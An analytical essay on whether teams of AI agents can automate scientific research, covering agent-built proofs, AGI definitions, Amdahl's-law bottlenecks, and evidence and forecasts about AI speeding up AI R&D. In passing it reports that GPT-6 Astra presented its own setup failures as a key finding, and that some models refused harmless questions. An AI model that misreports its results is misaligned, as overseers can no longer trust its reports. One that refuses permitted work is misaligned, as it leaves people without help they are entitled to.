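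Researchers gave groups of commercially available coding agents a narrow topic or a whole field to work on, along with papers, computing tools and permission to get more. They told the agents to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop, but supplied no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and the agents checked their work with proofs or computations where they could.

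Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Most of this seemed to be the incremental progress that makes up much of an ordinary scientist's work. Some of it came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had been on sale for almost two months, so the experiment didn't depend entirely on the newest systems. Gusev and Bernal Neira had previously built more elaborate research tools, which had worked less well.

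They estimate that a full review would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in what they have checked, but they don't yet know how much of the rest is correct or how much is new. The part they have checked may be easier to check than the rest. They released the agents' unedited output as it stood on 25 September, so anyone can examine it.

The backlog of unreviewed work could grow quickly. Suppose a research group needs 13 weeks to review what agents produce in three. If the agents keep running at the same speed, they will have produced more than four times as much new work by the end of the review. Improving the agents makes the backlog worse unless reviewing also gets faster.

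This is a serious problem for PASTA, because people would remain the scarce input that Karnofsky wanted AI to replace. Agents could build on results that nobody had reviewed, but then one mistake could affect all the work that depended on it. Lean removes much of the problem in mathematics, although somebody still has to check that a formal statement means what its author intended and judge whether the result matters. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a theoretical argument that human effort will remain proportional to the share of work that is truly new, however good the agents become. Reliable review by other agents would weaken that argument. The referees in the zeta project are encouraging because they caught errors in a proof, but a proof is easier to check than an explanation of why a catalyst works.

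### What the extra agents added

None of the mathematical projects reported comparing its team with a single agent that had the same model, tools and total budget, so the best evidence of what the extra agents added is how each result was found.

Each of the two main ideas in the zeta project came from a single agent. The ideas came in a fixed order, since the failed construction led to E2's brief and E2's result led to the push for two thirds. Using 6,000 agents instead of 60 would not have made these steps much faster. An earlier session had used about 1,000 short-lived agents, and Claude's account traces nothing in the two arguments to their output. That session left a list of 106 ideas, which later agents used mainly to avoid repeating old attempts.

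The team still saved time by trying many ideas at once. If each of 30 unsuccessful attempts had taken three hours, one agent trying them one at a time would have needed nearly four days. The team also included referees that had not helped write the proof. A single agent could check its own work in a fresh session, but it would then differ from a team mainly in how the work was scheduled.

Other major results seem to have needed no large team. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) credits the core of a new algorithm to an internal Claude model working without human input. The algorithm solves 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, in less than exponential time, which many computer scientists had assumed was impossible. In December, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that constructed a counterexample to settle the invariant subspace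 problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The model may have launched helpers in either case, but there is no public record of a team on the scale of those in the table.

The length of the result may explain part of the difference. One agent can consider a five-page counterexample all at once, but no agent could do that with 13 million lines of Lean. The Navier–Stokes report, at 166 pages, falls between the two. But length is a poor measure of how hard a result was to find, since a short proof can follow a very long search. The benefit of using many agents is therefore clearest for Fermat's Last Theorem, where the work was long and the agents could check each piece separately.

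Using many agents doesn't guarantee success. OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium problem and several others, using about 300 billion tokens. About 170 billion of those went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the only other solution OpenAI announced at the time was for the Euler equations. It later said that the same model had solved more than 100 further open problems. It would help a lot to know how many agents each of those took, because if most took only one, the size of the Navier–Stokes team would look less important than the quality of its model.

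These projects also provide little evidence about whether narrow systems could do the same work. E2, its referees and the agents whose attempts failed were all copies of one strong general-purpose model, and any of them could have been given a different task. Whether that model is an AGI is a separate question, but none of the teams had to work without it.

Fermat's Last Theorem would be a good place to try replacing the single model. Anthropic could keep the strong lead agent and use small models that only prove theorems as the 999 helpers, since Lean would reject their mistakes. If that worked, Anthropic could replace the lead as well. The hardest part for a weaker lead would probably be splitting the proof into true statements that the helpers could manage, because Lean can only check their proofs.

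## Whether the models in these teams already count as generally intelligent

The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean all ran on Claude Fable 5.2. The group had no generally intelligent member only if that model falls short of AGI. People who have tested the strongest models of late 2026 disagree about this, partly because they use different standards.

### Four standards

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and work, uses a fairly loose definition of AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. After trying Fable 5.2 before its release, he called it "almost" AGI. He still found that it fell well behind people in important areas of many tasks, though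 he no longer attributed this to simple errors or invented facts.

OpenAI judges general intelligence by whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". But Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the company didn't officially declare that it had built AGI. It also reported no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on Astra's test scores.

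ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, emphasizes learning over existing skill. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The strictest definition is the ability to do any task that people can routinely do, because failing at a single common task disqualifies a system.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on simple turn-based games without giving it the rules or the goal. The model has to find out what its moves do by trying them, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games.

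ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward notes it selects. The adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, respectively. Faisal (2026) also reports this result in *ARC Prize 2026*.

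The adapted score is probably the better measure of how general the model is, because keeping track of earlier reasoning isn't a skill specific to these games. A person who kept forgetting why she had made her last move would also do badly. But the standard score may be more relevant to teams. An agent that takes over a job from another agent usually gets only notes, and here the same model scored more than a third lower with only notes.

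Astra also learned efficiently. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested. It wrote down each game's rules as compact logical statements in a shorthand it had made up. This comes close to meeting ARC Prize's definition, but only in small abstract games, and the definition covers any skill. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found the result impressive but denied that it proved AGI. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. A high score may not even require a model that can do much else. Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can run offline, though the competition's games may have been easier or harder than the ones Astra played.

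### The breadth of recent results

Skill at games is weak evidence of skill at law or chemistry, so a wide range of achievements is better evidence that a model is general. Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, nearly a thousand security flaws found in the Linux operating system, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

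A list like this exaggerates the breadth of any one model, because several models and setups produced the results. A fairer measure is to give one model tasks from many fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and materials science. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, which is surprising for a model that can help settle open problems in mathematics.

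### Doing an employee's work

Epoch AI, the research group where Trammell works, has tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The October round used six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch graded the output by the standards it applies to employees' work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

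Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, a large improvement on its predecessor, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

A failure from October shows what was missing. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This is the same kind of error as mistaking old blood for cancer in the blood-test project, and it matters more for research than a cluttered chart does.

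Still, the test is harsher than "none of six" suggests. Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the test leaves out tasks that models can already do. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it, but editors revise much of good employees' work too.

OpenAI's account of its own research is similarly mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated research "intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Two months later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI figures showing that agents finished 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. The agents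 succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Evidently, a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail most of the time at some shorter ones.

### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models for failures that would surprise anyone who had seen them do mathematics. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote 136 such questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all, and gave every question to 18 models six times.

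The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score gives a model credit for a group of four questions only if it answers each one correctly four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2, which did much better than Astra at Epoch's work, scored only 73.7%.

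This doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people. Human raters, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' score on a single try. The comparison favoured the raters, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several older models had got wrong and at least three of four raters had got right. Nobody measured how consistent the raters were. A person with 90.8% accuracy who made mistakes at random would give 16 correct answers in a row about 21% of the time. Human mistakes probably cluster too, so the true figure would be higher than 21%, but might well be lower than Astra's.

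The models struggle with different kinds of questions than people do. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging which way something pointed. People found the visual questions easiest and did worst on the mathematical and logical ones, where the models did best. More reasoning also helped the models much less with images than with mathematics. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

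### Why uneven ability makes the definition matter

Suppose one model scores 80% in each of ten abilities, while another scores 100% in eight and zero in the other two. Both average 80%, but the second is better at most tasks and useless at any job that needs one of its two missing abilities. It would pass a test that required competence at most tasks but fail one that required it at all of them. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' post gives the real example of GPT-5, a 2025 model that scored about 57% on tests covering ten areas of cognition, but only about 24% under a scoring rule that penalises uneven results.

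People are also better at some things than others, but their abilities tend to go together. Someone who can prove a new theorem can nearly always count mugs, so employers and examiners can test a few abilities and assume the rest. That assumption fails for AI models. Whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra counts as generally intelligent depends on which standard is used, while almost any person would get the same result under all of them.

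| Standard | Do the best models meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Almost | Expert work in many fields, with some large gaps |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work | Probably not | Failure to meet Epoch's employee standard, and little physical work |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a person | Unknown | Success in unfamiliar games, but few tests of longer learning |
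| Does any task people routinely do | No | Physical tasks, some visual ones and much open-ended work |

People can disagree about whether a model is an AGI even when they use the same definition. Genewein and colleagues require only that an AGI be about as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks. The median person can't do research in theoretical physics or port a large program, so the best models arguably meet that standard already. But Genewein and colleagues write about AGI as something that may arrive within the next decade.

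### What each verdict means for collections

If a loose standard of general intelligence is right, the large teams of models at OpenAI and Anthropic are made up of general systems. Even impressive mathematical results from these teams then can't show whether a team of more limited models would be enough. A loose standard would also nearly settle whether a collection of limited systems could automate research before general systems arrived. It no longer could, because general systems would already exist while people were still choosing the problems and running the laboratories.

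Under the strictest standard for general intelligence, collections of AI systems with no generally intelligent member have already solved a Millennium Prize Problem. PASTA could easily arrive before AGI under this standard, since an AI that was a superb scientist but useless as a nurse wouldn't be an AGI. Karnofsky's claim that AGI isn't required would then be true, but we would learn very little from this about the narrow programs and bounded services that Drexler had in mind in 2019.

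Asking whether a model lacks any skill required for research is more useful than asking whether it is generally intelligent. If it lacks only unrelated skills, such as nursing and plumbing, one copy could in principle do the research alone, and a team would only make it faster. If it lacks a skill the research requires, such as reading microscope images or noticing flawed experiments, a team is enough only if another member has that skill.

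### Whether copies can fill one another's gaps

Copies of a model can make up for a shortage of time or memory, as the Fermat project showed, and voting among them can correct random errors. They help much less with mistakes the model makes every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* lets us estimate how many mistakes are of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on one try. If its errors had been random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, because nearly all its errors fell on the same few questions. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often at least one of four tries would be right, which is the best four copies could do if a perfect judge chose among their answers. For Astra this was 97.9%, so three extra copies would have corrected about one answer in a thousand.

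Weaker models benefit more from extra tries. For GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, four tries raised the figure from 74.8% to 85.4%. That fits MAKER's success with a small model on easy steps. As models improve, their random errors seem to decline faster than their systematic ones, so extra copies have less to correct.

The mathematical case for specialists leads to the same conclusion. Liao and colleagues attribute a team's advantage to its agents having different biases, with each agent's parameters suited to its own task. Copies share one set of parameters, so by their formula a thousand copies lose as much from compromising between tasks as one copy does. Different instructions can change what each copy pays attention to, but they can't improve its underlying abilities.

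Mixing models from different companies should help more. In Lee's breakdown of benchmark scores for Epoch, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in software engineering. On the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was 90.2% and Fable 5.2's was 62.4%. Some of Anthropic's models, and no other company's, also refused to answer a few harmless questions. A mixed team could have given those questions to another company's model.

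But models from different companies share some weaknesses. In one group of four questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and there were very few errors on the other three. Across groups in which at least three models failed at least one question, an average of 61% of the failures were on the hardest question, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question. A majority vote among companies would have got some of these questions wrong by a large margin.

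Narrow tools could fill many of the visual gaps. A language model that miscounts overlapping bacterial colonies on a dish can send the photograph to a program built to count them, and a thousand copies of the model can use the same program. The Virtual Lab divided its work in the same way. This works as long as the model uses the program when it needs to, which isn't guaranteed when every copy gives the same wrong number with equal confidence.

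Poor judgement is harder to fix this way. In Epoch's November test, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. A copy appointed as critic might therefore approve work that a human editor would send back. Critics can still catch definite mistakes, as the referees in the zeta project did when they found a gap in a proof. A fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra might also have spotted the token budget if asked to look for flaws in the setup. But if all current models tend to mistake a faulty experiment for a discovery, adding more of them won't supply the missing judgement, and a research team will need a person or a better model.

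## How much of research must be automated before progress accelerates

If a team of AI systems needs a person for one part of its research, that part can hold up the rest. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky concedes that automating 99% of the work might have far less effect than automating all of it. AI systems might propose experiments that only people can run, or run experiments themselves but have to wait for a regulator's permission. Even a collection that could do everything people do might spend most of its time waiting for experimental results.

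Karnofsky also worries about the forecasts he had relied on, which came from surveys where experts estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". He suspects that some of the experts pictured slightly weaker machines, or machines with human-level intelligence that nobody would trust with certain jobs. A good forecast for those machines could be much too early for PASTA.

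He replies that only a few activities would need such extreme automation. It might be enough for AI systems to develop better computers, solar panels, robots for mining and manufacturing, and space probes that build more computers in space, where energy and metal are plentiful. More energy and metal would allow more robots and computers, which would gather more energy and metal.

This removes some of the slowest steps, such as recruiting patients for clinical trials. It also suits a collection of limited systems, because none of them would need to know about medicine or contract law. But four industries still involve an enormous number of tasks. A chip factory takes years to build and depends on many suppliers of specialised machines and very pure chemicals. If people still had to do 1% of the work of making chips, the 99% problem would reappear there. Karnofsky admits that he hasn't described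 how AI could automate each activity, and that his confidence rests partly on conversations with people he considers well informed.

### What the last 1% costs

Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of a project by a factor of *a* and leaves the rest alone. If the project used to take a year, the automated part now takes *f*/*a* of a year and the rest still takes 1 − *f*. The whole project is therefore faster by a factor of

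1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*a*).

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a project can go, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does 99% of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes about 9.2 times as fast. Faster AI can bring that figure closer to 100 but not past it.

The missing 1% hardly matters while AI is moderately fast. When *a* is 10, automating the last 1% would raise the speed from 9.2 to 10, but when *a* is 1,000, it would raise the speed from about 91 to 1,000. The missing 1% therefore matters more as AI gets faster, which is a problem for Karnofsky's argument about very fast AI.

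A ninefold increase would still fit a century of research into about eleven years, which might well count as a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution. But Karnofsky's feedback loop requires each round of progress to speed up the next. If people keep doing a fixed 1% of the work, the loop slows as it approaches the limit set by that work, and it can't speed up again until somebody automates more of that 1% or finds more people to do it.

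The formula uses shares of the schedule, which can be very different from shares of the workload. In the cancer-test project, AI systems might do 99% of the planning, laboratory work and analysis. But if the project takes seven years and the researchers spend five of them waiting to see which volunteers fall ill, *f* is only two sevenths. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project just 1.4 times as fast.

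### When researchers can change the mix of work

Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same amount of each kind of work, but researchers can often do more of one kind and less of another. If simulations cost almost nothing, researchers who might once have tested thirty enzymes in a laboratory can simulate a million and test only the best three.

Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative cost of one task leads people to use about 5% less of it relative to other tasks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In a simple version of their model, *x*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, and output is

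*Y* = (average of *x*ᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1 or more, doing more of some tasks can raise output without limit. If σ is below 1, the scarce tasks limit how high output can go.

Suppose every task starts at 1 and AI then makes 99% of the tasks unlimited. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the unlimited tasks contribute nothing to the average and output is 0.01^(1/ρ). With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output can rise at most 100-fold. With σ = 0.2, ρ is −4 and the limit is about threefold.

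Those figures are for the case where the same people keep doing the remaining tasks. If everyone who used to do the other 99% could switch to these tasks and do them equally well, each task would get 100 times as much labour, and the ceilings would be 100 times as high, at 10,000 and 316.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5, staff stay | σ = 0.5, staff move | σ = 0.2, staff stay | σ = 0.2, staff move |
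|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 3.2 | 316 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 5,600 |

Amdahl's law applies when researchers can't substitute one task for another but can move all their time to the tasks that haven't been automated. If the rest of her work were automated, a researcher who used to spend 1% of her time approving experiments could spend all of it on approvals and handle 100 times as many.

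In practice, only some people could move. A programmer could learn to review code fairly quickly, but most couldn't run a clinical trial.

The ceiling can also keep rising. If AI took over half of the remaining tasks every year and staff did not move between tasks, the ceiling would double every year with σ = 0.5 and rise by about 19% a year with σ = 0.2. Progress can therefore speed up long before AI does everything. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, criticised the company's argument for overlooking that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

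### What happened to programmers' output

Programming is a good place to look for such bottlenecks because AI already writes so much code. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

Amdahl's law would give that result if coding made up about 36% of the work of releasing software and nothing else got faster. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. This calculation is rough, because the 180% is the top of a range and some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases rather than more of them.

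The second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), tracked 802 developers at one company that set out to remove the limit. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

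AI probably caused only part of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. Developers weren't assigned to AI tools at random, so the heaviest users may have been people who were about to produce more anyway. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra work wasn't just the old work cut into smaller pieces.

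The bottleneck moved to code review. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company responded by automating much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. People also commented on fewer of them.

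Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of the changes afterwards. This is encouraging because it suggests a company can automate a bottleneck soon after it appears. But the share of changes undone is a crude measure of quality, and a mistaken scientific result may go unnoticed for much longer than a broken program. The backlog that Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents created would be harder to clear through automation.

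The extra output also became expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. In surveys, workers have estimated gains of about twofold and fourfold, but METR (2026) warns that these reports should be treated with great caution and that research productivity is hard to infer from the amount of code.

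### Has AI already sped up AI research?

AI research is the narrowest activity that might start a feedback loop, and it avoids most of the slow physical work because its experiments run on computers. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For the assessment, a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

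The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) puts the pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the team weighed it.

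The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began to train models to reason through reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training with rewards). Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same one-time improvement later. Nobody credited AI coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

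METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about 2026. If reasoning training explains most of the change, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new rate without accelerating further, so another year of results would be a good test.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but thinks METR attributed too much of the acceleration to this. METR had ruled out one other cause, faster growth in the computing power used for training. But companies also use computing power to test ideas, and a company whose researchers have more ideas has a strong reason to buy more of it.

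Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power for experiments. If both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the proportional increase and computing power for 45%. Some of the extra labour may come from new employees rather than AI, so Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration was under half.

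### Computing power as a ceiling

Tadepalli's model sets no limit on how much extra labour can speed up progress, because its elasticity of substitution is 1. With the same computing power, 100 times as much labour would speed up progress about 12.6-fold. A different model could explain present conditions equally well but predict much slower progress. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, with a weight of 0.8 on labour and 0.2 on computing power, so that progress is 1 / (0.8/*L* + 0.2/*C*). Doubling the rate of progress without more computing power then takes about 2.7 times as much labour, compared with 3.5 times in Tadepalli's model. But 100 times as much labour speeds up progress only 4.8-fold, and no amount of labour can speed it up more than fivefold.

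Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the evidence from Anthropic counts against the extreme view that more research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. The evidence doesn't test the moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that computing power limits progress to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

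He divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Progress keeps accelerating only if the whole loop is strong enough for each improvement to lead to a larger one. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is 80% as large. A first gain of 10 points is then followed by gains of 8, 6.4 and so on, and the total levels off at 50 points. If each gain is instead 120% as large as the last, the gains keep growing until something else stops them.

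Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed and the other two slightly stronger, but he still thinks the result "could go either way". Naam thinks the loop is far too weak to sustain itself. The pace of progress could double in either case, because a weak loop can still produce a large one-time gain.

Computing power may be hard to replace partly because some algorithms work well only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and runs 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Automated researchers confined to small experiments might discard it. Davidson expects the effect to be small, based on a guess about how companies measure their progress, but would like them to publish the data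 that would settle the question.

Collections may have a modest advantage here. AI systems that do research run on the same chips as their experiments, so a company that replaces large agents with specialists that need fewer chips can run more experiments. Suppose a company splits its chips equally between agents and experiments, and specialists can do the agents' work with a tenth of the chips. Experiments would then get 95% of the chips rather than 50%. In Tadepalli's model, that would speed up progress by about a third, provided the specialists were as good at choosing experiments as the agents they replaced.

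### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents another sign of acceleration, OpenAI's record of pretraining loss measured on the company's own code. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of a large body of text, before it learns to answer questions. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and it falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the text that actually comes next.

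In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models in the record for METR and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027.

AI may have had little to do with the change so far. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years' worth of ordinary human research all at once. Greg Brockman described the company's new base model similarly around March 2026. On this account, OpenAI also had plenty of room to train larger models, and the improvement should slow once it has caught up.

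The figure of 7.1 depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, mostly through later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts it.

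Loss is therefore only a partial guide to what a model can do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, when pretraining quality is held fixed, open-weight reasoning models still improve over time about half as fast as the best open-weight models do overall. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

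The general capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this, METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output when solving a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). That remains a hypothesis. The break in loss is good evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but weak evidence of a feedback loop.

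### A forecast for 2027

The METR assessment led the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, to shorten its timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

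They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Reed would expect a much longer gap between the two milestones, because he thinks AI needs feedback from real work to become good at other fields.

The forecasters inferred from METR's figures that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

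They then used several methods to estimate when the automated researcher would arrive. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, mid-2028 by extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them, and late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI has automated. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The forecast moved later when they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

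Most of these methods rely on recent evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If progress has sped up only 1.4-fold and AI is responsible for half of that, AI's contribution is about 1.2-fold, the figure the forecasters used for May. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made errors, although they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. Davidson, who also took the report as strong evidence for shorter timelines, is less confident than they are that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

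Extrapolating from early gains can also greatly overestimate later ones, because it can miss a bottleneck that hasn't begun to matter. In Amdahl's law with *f* = 0.9, doubling the AI speedup from 2 to 4 raises the overall speedup from 1.8 to 3.1, but doubling it from 32 to 64 raises the overall speedup only from 7.8 to 8.8.

### Would these milestones miss a collection?

Some definitions seem to describe a single system. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defined an "Automated Coder" as "an AI" that the leading company would value more than its human software engineers. Read literally, this excludes a group of specialized systems that together do the same work. AI Futures Project's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* described the same milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off those engineers than stop using "AIs". The change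 to the singular probably wasn't deliberate, and the company's choice would be the same whether it used one system or many.

Forecasters predict these milestones using measurements such as the length of programming task that a model can complete and an index of its benchmark scores. Testers usually apply both to one model at a time, so they could miss progress that comes from combining models. If a company joined a weak planner, a protein predictor and a good error-checker into a system that could do a biologist's job, research might speed up while each component's score stayed the same. Testers could avoid this problem by scoring the whole system as if it were one model, as Sakana AI did with its orchestrators.

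Measures of a company's output don't have this problem. Merged code, employees' reports and the pace of new results all reflect whatever mixture of systems the company uses. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind. The company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said it may meet this threshold very soon, and Cotra thinks it already has.

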